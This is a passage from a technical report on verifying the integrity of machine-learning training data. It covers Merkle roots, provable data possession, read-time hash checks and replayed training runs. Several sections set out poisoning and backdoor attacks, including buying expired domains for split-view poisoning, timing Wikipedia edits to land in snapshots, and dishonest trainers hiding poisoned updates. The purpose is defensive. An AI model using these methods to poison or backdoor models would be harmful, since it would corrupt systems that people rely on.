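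The owner raises T to the power e to cancel d, then divides out the h(Wᵢ) terms, leaving g^M. The owner then raises g^M to the power s, hashes the result and compares this hash with the provider's.

Suppose the chosen blocks are the numbers 7 and 4 and the coefficients are 3 and 5. Then M is 3 × 7 + 5 × 4 = 41, and the owner computes g^41 from the tags. If someone has changed the 4 to a 6, the provider's sum is 51 and the two hashes differ. The provider cannot make a tag for the 6 because it does not know d. It also cannot prepare for the check by keeping only the sum of the blocks, because the coefficients are new each time. The random s prevents it from reusing an old answer. Ateniese and colleagues prove that a provider cannot pass without the chosen blocks, assuming among other things that the mathematical problem behind RSA encryption is hard.

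In provable data possession, the tags for a 4 GB file split into 4 KB blocks take up another 128 MB. The challenge is 168 bytes long and the answer 148 bytes. If the provider has corrupted 1% of the blocks, checking 460 blocks has a more than 99% chance of detecting it. Downloading those blocks with their Merkle proofs would take about 2.2 MB, so the saving is small, but it grows with the sample. Detecting tampering with 250 documents among 10 million takes 119,000 samples. If each document were 4 KB long, the verifier would have to download nearly 580 MB, while the answer in provable data possession would still be 148 bytes. But the provider would have to read all 119,000 documents and do a computationally intensive calculation for each.

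Only the holder of the secret key can run the basic form of this check, which excludes customers of the finished model and other outsiders. Ateniese and colleagues also describe a version that anyone can run. In that version, the owner publishes some of the key material and the provider returns M itself, which makes the answer slightly larger than one block.

Ateniese and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like any form of sampling, can miss small corruptions. They propose storing the file with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant blocks that the owner can use to reconstruct damaged ones. An attacker then has to damage many blocks to do lasting harm, and sampling is good at detecting damage on that scale. In their analysis, this reduces the chance of a successful attack from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10 billion.

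This protection is limited for training data because the code can restore a poisoned document only if someone knows the document is wrong. A trainer who just reads the stored text will train on the poisoned version, even if the redundant blocks are intact. To find out which documents need repair, the trainer has to do a full check, verifying each document when reading it.

*Distributed Machine Learning Oriented Data Integrity Verification Scheme in Cloud Computing Environment* applies the sampling method of provable data possession to training data that several machines share. Witanto and colleagues object that the scheme relies on an outside auditor whom everyone must trust.

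Newer systems give part of the auditor's work to a blockchain. Filecoin, a network that pays people to store files, launched its own version on its main network in May 2025 (Vaughan, 2025, *Filecoin News 109*). It uses Merkle trees instead of tags. According to Filecoin's *About PDP*, a contract issues random challenges using drand, a public source of random numbers, and the storage provider answers with Merkle proofs. This means the provider cannot choose the challenges, and no single auditor has to issue them.

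Filecoin Foundation's *Introducing Proof of Data Possession (PDP)* lists AI datasets among the uses of PDP and says each challenge needs 160 bytes of data, regardless of the dataset's size. This is convenient for proving that a provider has kept the files it is paid to store. But as the dataset grows, a sample of fixed size becomes less likely to include any of a fixed number of poisoned documents.

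A contract can also tie payment to the result. *A Blockchain-Based Privacy-Preserving Scheme for Integrity Verification and Fair Payment* (Li, Jin and Ahmad, 2026) describes a scheme in which the user encrypts the file, tags its blocks and challenges the provider in much the same way. If the provider's proof is valid, the contract pays the storage fee, and if not, the provider owes compensation. This gives the provider a reason to look after the data. It could also penalize an honest provider, since the proof fails in the same way whether the provider lost the file or a thief overwrote it with the customer's password.

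Provable data possession is useful between upload and training, or when an outsider wants to check that the stored data is intact without downloading it. It adds little for the trainer, who needs the data on their own machine and can hash it there.

### After a mismatch

When a check fails, the trainer should stop before the training program reads any data. To rule out an innocent cause, the verifier can then download the file again in case the transfer damaged it, confirm that the root and the stored files belong to the same version, and find out whether anyone has recompressed the files or saved them in another format.

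If the mismatch remains, the verifier can find the changed files by comparing the stored hash tree with a new one or by checking each file. Saving a copy of the altered files before replacing them preserves the differences as evidence. A failing disk usually leaves unreadable bytes, so a label file that still opens normally but now labels 48 trucks as cars suggests a change by a person or program that understood the format.

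An intruder who still has a working password can undo a repair within minutes, so before restoring anything, the owner should replace the passwords and keys that allow writing to the bucket.

The check doesn't repair altered data, as Tadi and colleagues stress, so the owner needs another copy. Witanto and colleagues include regular encrypted backups in their architecture and restore the latest one after an attack. That backup may contain the alteration if it was made after the data was changed. The owner can instead work back through the backups until one matches the registered root. Any copy that matches is good, whoever kept it.

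Comparing copies with each other is less reliable than comparing them with a registered digest. DuraCloud, a service that preserves digital collections, routinely checks that each stored object is identical to its replica. If a file is damaged, the service's *Checksum Verification* instructions tell users to find out which copy is valid and upload it again. But if an alteration had already spread to the replica, the check would pass. With a digest recorded at registration, the user could tell that both copies were wrong.

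If no good copy exists, the owner can remove the affected files and register the rest as a new version. That may be harmless for a few photographs among a million. In the vehicle-sound data, it would remove about a quarter of the truck clips from the training set, so the owner would do better to label them again.

A hurried engineer might clear the error by registering the root of the current files. Every later check would then pass, and the altered data would become the official dataset. The person who can register a new root should therefore not be the one under pressure to start training.

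The owner also needs to know how long the altered files were in place. The last full check that passed gives the earliest possible date. A sampled check that passed later is weaker evidence, because it may have missed the change. Any model trained after the last full check that passed is suspect, and the owner should either test it for the specific fault that the altered files would cause, such as mistaking trucks for cars, or retrain it on restored data. The provider's access logs may show which credential was used to make the change and what else it was used to open. If the logs do not reach back to the last full check that passed, the owner should assume that every credential that allowed writing to the bucket during that time was compromised.

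## Making sure the model trains on the data that was checked

A successful check applies to the bytes that the verifier downloaded. If the training program then fetches the dataset from the cloud store again, it may get different bytes. The audits of Tadi and colleagues end once the verifier has compared the files, so they don't establish that a later download matches what was checked. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies the flaw in AI agents, where an attacker changes something after an agent reads it but before the agent relies on it.

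Suppose the road-sign company checks its million photographs at noon and starts training at one. At half past twelve, an intruder with a stolen password replaces `labels.csv`. The model learns the wrong labels even though the check was correct, and the intruder can put the original file back afterwards so that the next check passes too. A dishonest provider doesn't need to time the change, because it can send the original data to the verifier and altered data to the trainer.

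An attacker could still change the data after it has been checked and training has begun. If the program streams the files from the cloud, it downloads them again on each pass through the dataset, and any of these downloads could be altered.

### Checking the bytes that the model reads

Training on the copy that passed the check keeps later changes in the cloud from reaching the model. The trainer downloads the dataset once, computes the root from the files on its own disk, and trains from those same files. For 200 GB of photographs the storage costs almost nothing, but 10 TB takes several large drives, or shared storage if many machines train together.

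The local copy is safe only if nobody else can write to the disk that holds it. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) assumes that attackers can also tamper with files on the user's own storage. It cites the case of an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged the company's internal models. If the trainer rents its machines from the cloud provider, the provider controls the local disk as well.

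Some file systems can verify data each time a program reads it. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* describes a feature that builds a Merkle tree for a file, makes the file read-only and checks every later read against the tree, so that reads of corrupted data fail. Facebook (2021) calls this lazy verification, as opposed to eager verification, which processes all the data in advance. The tree holds 32 bytes for each 4,096-byte block, so it adds less than 1% to the storage.

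The trainer has to turn on the protection before comparing the files with the registered root. Otherwise, someone could change a file after the comparison but before it becomes read-only. An intruder with enough rights could also delete a protected file and put another under the same name. To detect this, the training program can read the digest that Linux is enforcing and compare it with the one noted during the check. This digest differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest because Linux computes it through the tree. These measures don't work if the intruder controls the operating system.

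The training program can also do the checking. It keeps a copy of the dataset's tree of digests, about 64 MB for a million files, and verifies it against the registered root at the start. Whenever it loads a photograph into memory, it hashes those bytes, compares the resulting leaf with its copy of the tree, and decodes the same bytes. The program can therefore stream from an untrusted store, because the bytes it trains on are the ones it checked. It must hash the data again on every pass. At the 1.88 GB per second that one core of the AMD processor reached, hashing 200 GB takes 106 seconds, so 90 passes would use about 2 hours 40 minutes of one core's time.

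The program must stop when a file fails the check. If it skips bad files instead, an attacker could remove stop signs from the training data by corrupting every stop sign image. Large packed files need several leaves each, or the program would have to read a whole file before using any record in it.

Gan and Ghodsi moved the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the computation in training. Because training programs shuffle the examples and a Merkle root depends on their order, Gan and Ghodsi used a lattice hash, which adds up the digests of the examples. The program splits each digest into 16-bit numbers and adds the numbers in the same position, discarding any carry. If one position holds 40,000, 30,000 and 10,000 for three examples, the total is 80,000 − 65,536 = 14,464 in any order. After the last batch, the program checks the totals against a value signed by the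 data's provider.

Gan and Ghodsi tested this on 50,000 small images and 40,000 short texts. With 32 examples in a batch, authentication took 13% of the data-loading time for images and 5% for text, compared with 41% and 76% when an ordinary processor did the hashing. But the total is complete only at the end of a pass through the data, when the model has already trained on any altered examples. An image model can return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before that pass. A language model that reads its text only once would finish training before the check could detect a change. Gan and Ghodsi also describe an image's digest as the hash of its decoded pixels, which suggests that it leaves out the label. If so, relabelling 48 trucks as cars would not change the total.

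Pinning stored versions avoids extra hashing. Many object stores can keep old versions of a file, each with its own identifier. The verifier records the identifiers of the versions it hashes, and the training program requests those versions. The trainer must pay to store the old versions. Pinning protects against an attacker who can write new versions, but not against a dishonest provider, which can return any bytes under any identifier.

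All these remedies depend on the training software. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) recommends validating the code, the binary packages and the container (the bundle in which the software runs) before training. Otherwise an attacker could delete the line that compares the digests.

### Data made from the registered data

Models rarely train on the files that the owner collected. A language model trains on numbered tokens that another program made from the text, and Dahme's vehicle-sound network trained on spectrograms rather than the recordings. Cleaning, shrinking and converting data all create new files, which a root computed from the originals does not cover. An attacker with access to the folder of spectrograms can therefore change the training data without altering the registered recordings.

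Dahme rates the recordings, the feature manifest and spectrogram generation as highly exposed to backdoor attacks, and proposes that each stage sign its output before the next stage uses it. The program that makes the spectrograms would check the signature on the recordings and sign its own results, and the training program would check that signature. Dahme chose ML-DSA-65, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, because a dataset's history may matter for a decade or more.

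A signature shows which key approved the files, but not that the stage did its work correctly. Dahme builds the Merkle tree after the spectrograms are ready. If an intruder has changed the conversion program so that it stamps a white square on some truck spectrograms, the tree will match the altered spectrograms. Each leaf contains the digests of both the recording and its spectrogram, but this only shows that the signer paired the two.

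Repeating the conversion gives stronger evidence. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) proposes splitting the pipeline so that ordinary hash checks cover the steps with reproducible results, such as preprocessing. For tokenising, the owner could register the root of the text, the digest of the tokenising program with its settings, and the root of the tokens. A verifier then runs the same program on the registered text and compares the resulting root with the registered one, which takes as much computing as the original conversion. This works well for tokens because they are whole numbers. Spectrograms contain decimal numbers that different machines may round differently, so for these the owner must also specify the software versions and perhaps the processor.

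Image-training programs often crop or flip each picture at random just before use, without saving the changed picture to disk. The trainer can make these steps repeatable only by recording the program's digest and its random seed.

### A trainer who may cheat

A contractor can download the registered dataset, pass every check and then train on something else. It may want to skip part of the training to save money, add the test questions to make the model look better, or plant a backdoor. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* points out that the hash of a finished model authenticates the file but does not show how the model was produced.

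A log written by the trainer does not prove which data the model was trained on. In Xu and colleagues' ledger, the trainer records the documents used in each step and a commitment to the model's weights (its parameters). Xu and colleagues acknowledge that checking these records does not verify the training itself. A dishonest trainer could list the registered documents but train on others, so someone has to repeat at least part of the computation.

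Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, worked out how to do this with a hash tree. Berghoff, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, puts into the leaves everything needed to reproduce the training:

- the design of the network and its initial weights
- the training method, its settings and its random seeds
- the digest of every training example
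- the examples used at each step, in order.

The trainer signs the root. In a full check, the verifier checks the signature, the leaves and the data, then repeats the whole training run to see whether it produces the same model. This ties the model directly to the data, but it takes as much computation as the original training and assumes that the same inputs always give the same weights. That assumption often fails on different GPUs, because they add numbers in different orders and round differently.

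For a partial verification, the trainer also saves checkpoints and puts their weights into the tree. The verifier picks some of the transitions between checkpoints at random and repeats only those. The chance of catching a cheat follows the same rule as in a sampled check of stored files. If the trainer falsifies five of 2,500 transitions and the verifier repeats 50, the cheating goes undetected about 90% of the time. Berghoff estimates that each checkpoint of a network with 134 million weights takes up to 2 GB of storage, including the tree and the training method's own data, or up to 5 TB for 2,500 checkpoints.

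Berghoff found a more serious attack. A trainer can claim that one transition took an ordinary number of steps when it actually took many more, all on poisoned data. The verifier can discover this only by repeating that transition, which it has a 2% chance of picking in the same example. Berghoff suggests favouring transitions in which the weights changed unusually, but notes that the trainer could spread the change over neighbouring transitions to hide it.

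Experiments on a similar method confirm that detection depends on how many segments of the training run the cheating affects. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights and replayed 10 segments of 50 steps from each run. The replay caught every run in which the trainer had corrupted at least 10% of the training examples, since this affected every segment. When the trainer had skipped 10% of the training and invented the records, 31% to 47% of the runs passed. If the trainer tampers with a single segment, the chance of detection is 1.5% to 12%.

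The replay took less than 1.5 seconds, but verification as a whole required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as retraining, mainly because the verifier also trains a reference model. Nguyen and colleagues planned to put the Merkle roots of the checkpoints on a ledger but did not implement this. Their protocol also does not require the segments to join up, so a trainer could show segments from an honest run and deliver a model from a different one.

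### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, make the trainer's own computer produce the evidence. A special program runs beside the training program and writes a certificate, a chain of signed records with one for each update of the weights. For every update, it:

1. records fingerprints of the weights and of the optimiser state (the running values that the training method keeps), and a hash of the batch of data
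2. lets the update run, then fingerprints the new weights and state
3. decides from a hash of these records whether to test the update, which happens 1% of the time
4. if it does, repeats the update from the recorded batch and compares the results.

The updates to be tested are chosen after the records are fixed, so the trainer cannot cheat only on the untested ones. The special program also checks the size of the update code, because a trainer could otherwise hide undeclared data in it.

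Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the program first multiplies each weight matrix by a narrow matrix of fixed random numbers and hashes the much smaller result. If the narrow matrix has l columns, a change to one row of the weights can go unnoticed only if it alters at least l + 1 numbers in that row. A hidden change must therefore alter many weights, so the program is more likely to find it by testing a weight at random. Liu and Sharma tried to change a model's behaviour while keeping the fingerprint the same, and the fingerprint detected every attempt.

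For text, the certificate also contains a rolling hash of every short run of tokens. For example, with runs of three tokens, a multiplier of 10 and the prime 97, the tokens 4, 7, 2 give 4 × 100 + 7 × 10 + 2 = 472, which leaves a remainder of 84 after division by 97. If the next token is 5, the next run is 7, 2, 5, which gives 725 and a remainder of 46. In practice, the runs are longer and the prime is much larger. To check whether a passage was in the training data, a verifier computes the rolling hashes of its runs and looks for them in the certificate. If they are missing, the trainer did not declare that exact passage, but a reworded version could still be in the data.

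This can connect the certificate to a registered dataset. A verifier who has the registered text, arranged into the same batches the trainer used, can look for values in the certificate that match nothing in the text, which would reveal added data. Replay covers the case where the trainer declared the registered text but used something else.

For a model of 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs, the method increased the time per update by a factor of at most 1.19 and GPU memory use by a factor of at most 1.11. Checking the certificate takes one pass on a single processor core. Liu and Sharma inserted, removed and replaced training text, and report near-certain detection when the amount changed was any that earlier studies found sufficient for poisoning.

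These figures are based on tampering that is spread evenly over the training run. If 250 updates contain undeclared data, the chance of testing at least one is 1 − 0.99^250, or 92%. If the trainer packs the same data into 10 updates, the chance falls to about 10%. Poison concentrated in so few updates might be less effective, but the replay would probably miss it.

The evidence also depends on a program that runs on a computer the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma scramble its code so that the trainer can run it but, they assume, cannot extract its secret keys or imitate it. They gave the program to an AI coding agent, which failed to forge a certificate in eight hours. However, a determined attacker could spend months on it, and they had no professional audit and do not claim that the protection is complete. They also describe a slower version that removes the assumption about the scrambled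 code by producing a mathematical proof that the program ran correctly. The verifier must also have the initial weights, since a backdoor already in them would not appear as a false update.

### OVIG

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is a system for owners who pay a provider to train an existing model further. Other people repeat the provider's work, and a blockchain record fixes what they should repeat. Before training, the owner puts the Merkle roots of the dataset and the initial model on-chain, along with the training method, random seeds and data order. These determine which examples belong in each step.

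The provider saves the model's state at regular intervals during training and records the root of the saved states on-chain. A random value generated afterwards, such as the hash of a later block, determines which intervals a committee tests. For each selected interval, its members obtain the saved state and the data, check both against the registered roots, and repeat the training steps. Each interval starts from the state that ended the previous one, and the first and last states must match the registered initial model and the delivered model. A provider that delivers a model from another run would therefore have to record a false result for at least one interval.

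The committee compares gradients, the numbers used to update each weight. Su and colleagues first measured how much gradients differ when honest trainers use different GPUs, and set the limit on the allowed difference at three times that. They then altered the data in some intervals, for example by changing a single token in the input to a language model. Every altered interval failed the replay check. In tests on the language model Qwen3-4B that replayed one step at a time, the differences averaged about 700 times the limit. The highest false alarm rate was 1.1%, when they reused a limit set on one dataset for another.

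In their example, a provider trains 24.9 million of the model's weights for a million steps and saves the model's state every 2,000 steps. Five committee members repeating 5% of the intervals between saves would increase the total computation by 14.3%. The transactions use about 801,833 gas, which would cost seven cents on Ethereum at late-2026 prices.

As with the other replay methods, the chance of detection depends on how many parts of the run the trainer altered:

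| Method | Share of the run repeated | 1 part altered | 10 parts altered | 250 parts altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berghoff, 2,500 transitions | 2% | 2% | 18% | over 99% |
| Liu and Sharma, single updates | 1% | 1% | 10% | 92% |
| Su and colleagues, 500 intervals | 5% | 5% | 40% | over 99% |

A part in the last row contains 2,000 steps, so a provider can do a lot of damage in just one. Su and colleagues make up for the low chance of detection with a deposit, which the provider loses if it fails a test. Cheating does not pay if

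deposit > (cost saved + (1 − p) × V) ÷ (p − f) − payment

where p is the chance of detection, f is the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest provider, and V is what the provider gains from cheating undetected. For this example they calculate a deposit of about $493. That may be enough to stop a provider from skipping work, but a backdoor could be worth far more. With p at 5%, f at 0.5% and V at $10,000, the deposit would have to be about $211,000, ignoring the cost saved and the payment. A saboteur who does not care about money would not be deterred at all.

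Su and colleagues also assume that most committee members are honest, and that whoever measured the limit did so honestly. The committee needs access to the training data, and the system does not keep it private. A company could use the system for road signs photographed in public, but a hospital could not use it for patient records without letting the committee read them.

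## What a matching hash does not show

A successful check shows that the files the verifier hashed are byte-for-byte identical to those used to compute the registered root, provided nobody has stolen the owner's key or exploited a flaw in the contract. The check helps the model only if the training program reads the same bytes. It does not show whether the data was correct when the owner registered the root.

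According to Santos, whose contract records the steps of AI-assisted programming, anyone can check whether the operator later rewrote, reordered or deleted an entry, whether the entry existed by the time of its block, and which key recorded it. The chain does not show whether the content is true, because the operator can invent an entry before recording it, though any later change to that entry would be detectable.

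For the road-sign dataset, the record shows that the company's address had committed to a particular set of files by a particular time. It does not show that the photograph labelled "stop" contains a stop sign. It also does not show who took the photographs, since a stranger could hash a public collection and register the root under their own address. The root does not even show that a dataset exists until somebody produces files that match it, because the contract would accept 32 random bytes.

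### Data that was wrong before hashing

Tadi and colleagues' guarantees do not cover data that was already wrong when the owner computed the root. Suppose an intruder relabels the 48 truck clips as cars the day before the owner hashes the vehicle-sound dataset. The root then covers the false labels, and every later check succeeds. Correcting the labels a month later would make the check fail.

The same limit applies in federated learning, where several hospitals, for example, train a shared model by each training on its own patient records and sending in only the resulting changes to the model. In *iGRAIL*, Das, Banerjee and Mohanty (2026) use a blockchain to confirm that each set of changes comes from an authorised hospital and has not been altered or sent before. They acknowledge that cryptographic checks alone cannot detect harmful changes sent by a hospital with valid credentials.

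Web data can change between the time someone selects it and the time someone downloads it. LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, is distributed as a list of captions and web addresses, and each trainer downloads the images from other people's websites. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that some domain names on such lists have expired. Anyone can buy an expired domain and send trainers a different image from the old address. The researchers call this split-view poisoning because the person who compiled the list and the person who downloads from it see different data.

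"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" reports that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. To find out what an attacker could do with fewer, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy, left the captions unchanged, and trained a model on that copy. The model misclassified the targeted image in 60% of trials. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

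Carlini and colleagues also bought expired domains from ten datasets and logged the requests they received. They answered these only with error messages, but over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that anyone had already used the attack and found none. The one suspicious domain in Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a set of 3.3 million captioned images, belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements.

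Whether a registered root helps here depends on what the owner hashes, and when. A root over the addresses and captions does not cover the images. The publishers of LAION-5B, a larger collection, released hashes of this kind, which have the same weakness as a root computed from document IDs. A root over the images is no better if the owner downloads them after the attacker has bought the domain. An attacker can buy a domain before the dataset is published. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. The owner should therefore hash each image when collecting it rather than after the dataset is complete.

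Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a SHA-256 digest beside each address, so that the download program can discard any image that does not match. Six datasets adopted this, and the researchers added the check as an option to img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. But publishing digests achieves little if nobody compares them. Two older collections of face photographs already came with digests, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each checked them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no digests.

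### Wikipedia's snapshots

An attacker may need control of a page for only a few minutes. Wikipedia publishes regular copies of all its articles, called snapshots, and many language models train on them. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken in the meantime keeps the false text permanently. Carlini and colleagues found that the copying program visits English articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given article:

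expected time = start of this snapshot + (time it reached the article last time − start of last snapshot)

If the last snapshot began at midnight and reached the article at 9:20, the attacker edits the article shortly before 9:20 on the next snapshot day. Most predictions of when the snapshot would reach an article were right to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. For 22 of the 35 other languages they studied, the estimate was higher, up to 25.3%. They made no edits, and they expect that Wikipedia's bans and limits on editing speed would keep a real attacker well below these figures. But an attacker who wants to plant a few hundred documents needs far less than 6.5% of Wikipedia.

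If a Wikipedia snapshot includes vandalized text, its hash will still match, because the false text was there when the snapshot was hashed. Researchers estimate that if Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and applied its trusted editors' corrections before release, the share of vandalism caught would rise from about 50% to 90%. A data owner can do the same by freezing a collection, reviewing it for some days and registering only the reviewed version. Hashing the files at the start of the review as well would let the owner check whether anything other than the reviewers' corrections had changed.

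Finding poison already in the data requires other methods. The owner can screen the data for suspicious records, but these can be hard to spot. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents resembled ordinary technical notes. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. Testing the finished model can also help, as in Dahme's separate check of each class, but a backdoor test has to include the right trigger. Santos recommends signing data where it originates and keeping signed records of each processing step.

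These defences work better alongside a registered root. After the owner screens a dataset, the root makes it hard for anyone to restore the rejected records unnoticed. If the owner finds poisoned records later, they can check which registered version first contained them and retrain the models built on that version or any later one.

### Harmless changes that raise alarms

Carlini and colleagues measured how often non-malicious changes alter an image's hash. In 2023, they downloaded the CC3M images again from the same addresses and compared them with a copy from 2018. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded the other 1.8 million, or replaced them with better copies. A trainer who discarded every mismatch would be left with one-third of the original dataset.

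With so many false alarms, a mismatch is poor evidence of an attack. If an attacker had replaced 0.01% of the 2.9 million images, only 290 of the 1.8 million mismatches would be poisoned images. Someone checking by hand would look at about 6,000 harmless images for each poisoned one.

Perceptual hashes, which COYO-700M includes, are similar for pictures that look alike, so they would raise fewer alarms. But an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues conclude that switching to perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attacks. They found no method that tolerates honest changes and still stops an attacker.

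The problem is much smaller for a dataset in the owner's bucket, where files should change only when the owner changes them. The owner's engineers will cause most alarms there. For example, they might pack a million photographs into 1,000 large files, called shards, and later repack them into 2,000 so that more machines can read them at once. Repacking changes every file, even though the photographs stay the same. If the owner gives each photograph its own leaf and orders the leaves by the photographs' names, repacking does not change the root, but the verifier has to unpack the shards before hashing.

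Re-encoding changes the photographs, so any cryptographic hash of them will change too. The simplest solution is to leave the registered files alone, save the converted ones under new names and register them as a separate dataset. False alarms are worth some effort to avoid, because a trainer who has dismissed ten of them may dismiss the next alarm without checking it.

### Datasets that keep growing

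The owner has to register a new root whenever the dataset grows. A company that collects photographs every day might do this 365 times a year, and each registration gives an attacker a chance to have altered data recorded as the official version.

Suppose a program hashes everything in the bucket at midnight and registers the result. An intruder who changes `labels.csv` at three in the afternoon has to avoid a check for only nine hours, because at midnight the program registers the altered file and later checks against the latest root succeed. The intruder doesn't need the owner's private key, since the owner's program signs the transaction. Tadi and colleagues also exclude this case, in which an attacker controls the process that computes the root.

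The program can close most of this gap by checking the existing files against the previous root before it registers anything, and by hashing new files before they reach the cloud. It should stop if an old file has changed. Outsiders can confirm that an update left the old files alone if the owner only ever adds leaves at the end of the tree. In the earlier five-object example, the first four objects alone would have the root x1234, and adding the fifth gives

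R = P(x1234, ℓ5)

A verifier who knows the old root x1234 and the new root R needs only the leaf ℓ5 to confirm that the first four objects are unchanged. This is called a consistency proof, and for a dataset of a million files it takes about 20 digests. Tadi and colleagues mention tamper-evident logs that use such proofs, but their contract accepts any new root from the owner.

To use consistency proofs, the owner has to order the files by arrival instead of by name. The labels also need a different arrangement, because adding a line to `labels.csv` changes the first leaf. The owner can give each batch of photographs its own label file or put each label into the leaf of its photograph.

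A contract could require a consistency proof with every registration, which would stop an attacker from changing old records through an ordinary update. Corrections to old labels would then need a separate function, perhaps one that requires two signatures. The proof would not stop an attacker from adding 250 poisoned documents to the next batch, so someone would still have to review new documents.

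Registering less often makes that review more practical. A company that publishes one version a month has 12 registrations a year to examine, and a person can read a list of the files that each one adds, changes or removes. Photographs that arrive during the month are not protected by the chain until the next version is registered, but this matters little if nobody trains on them before then.

### Records that outsiders can guess

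The guessing that can identify a one-character label file from its digest also works on many personal records. Suppose a hospital gives each patient record its own leaf, and a record consists of a date of birth, a sex and one of 1,000 diagnosis codes. A century has about 36,500 dates, so there are about 73 million possible records (36,500 × 2 × 1,000). Anyone who has a patient's leaf and knows the file name can hash every possibility until one matches. At the speed of Tadi and colleagues' Python program, this would take less than two minutes.

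The contract holds only the root, which depends on every record at once, so guessing records from it is much harder. But a Merkle proof contains other people's digests, so a patient who asks for proof that their own record is in the dataset may receive the next patient's leaf. In the scheme of Tadi and colleagues, the file of tree digests beside the data also contains every leaf, so anyone who can read that file can try to guess every record.

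Adding a secret random number, called a salt, prevents this here too:

ℓᵢ = SHA256(0x00 ‖ SHA256(kᵢ) ‖ SHA256(sᵢ ‖ Dᵢ))

Here sᵢ is the salt for record i, 32 random bytes. The salt also hides the file name, because nobody can test a guess at the name without knowing the other half of the leaf. The salts for a million records take 32 MB, and the owner has to store them privately and give them to verifiers along with the data. Each record needs its own salt, because a patient who received a shared salt to check their own record could use it to guess the others.

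### The right to erasure

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data. A photograph of a road sign may show a face or a number plate, so such requests can affect the road-sign company as well as the hospital. A public blockchain has no practical way to delete an entry.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addresses this conflict in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*. It published a draft for consultation in April 2025 and adopted the final version on July 7, 2026. The Board treats a hash of personal data as personal data, even if the hash is salted. It considers a hash without a salt or secret key generally insufficient for a public blockchain. If the salt is good, the Board accepts that the hash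 should no longer be linkable to the person once the organisation has deleted the salt, provided that nobody has leaked the salt or broken the algorithm.

This reasoning suggests how an owner could erase one record without a new registration, although the guidelines do not mention Merkle roots. Suppose somebody who appears in `signs/0003.jpg`, the fourth of the five objects, asks the company to delete the picture. The company deletes the file and its salt but keeps the leaf ℓ4, which is then a meaningless 32-byte number. A verifier can still compute R from ℓ4 and the leaves of the four remaining files. The company should also sign a list of the records it has erased, so that a verifier can tell a lawful deletion from an intruder's.

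Deleting the salt works only if every copy is deleted, including those in backups and those held by trainers, because anyone who kept the picture and its salt can still show that the picture was in the dataset. Salts offer little protection for a dataset that anybody may download, since the owner has to publish them for outsiders to run the check and cannot make strangers delete their copies.

It is unclear how far the Board would approve of hashes even if they are salted. In one passage, it presents salted hashes as a way to reduce risk, and in another it advises against putting personal data on a blockchain in hashed form. If personal data must go on a blockchain, the Board prefers a form that serves only as proof that the data exists, such as a commitment or a keyed hash. Some respondents to its consultation asked it to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant, but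 it did not do so (EDPB, 2026). An owner who salts every leaf can reasonably argue that the record complies, but has no guarantee that it does.

The Board also asks organisations to consider whether they need a blockchain at all, and to prefer a permissioned one if they do. A public chain is appropriate only if the purpose requires public access. Blockchain addresses can also be personal data when someone can link them to a person. A company should therefore register datasets from its own address rather than an employee's, because the employee might later ask for the address to be removed.

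### The December 2026 cryptography warnings

The scheme depends on SHA-256 and on the blockchain's signatures. In early December 2026, it became less clear how long some widely used cryptography would remain safe. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

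According to the companies' statement, the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. One of these standards, SLH-DSA, builds signatures entirely out of hash functions, and some versions of it use SHA-256. Somebody who could find a second file to match a given SHA-256 digest could probably attack those versions too, so SHA-256 likely still prevents a cloud provider from substituting data. The statement is weaker evidence about collisions, because the designers of SLH-DSA avoided relying on collision resistance.

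The blockchain's signatures are more doubtful. Ethereum's accounts and validators both sign with elliptic-curve methods, which the post-quantum standards are meant to replace. The companies support the US government's call for a faster move to those standards, which suggests that the weaknesses are in elliptic-curve methods or other older public-key methods, such as RSA. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the statement does not specify whether the elliptic-curve mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures is affected. Ethereum accounts use the same curve. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the AI companies have not broken encryption but believe that they plausibly could with enough computing power.

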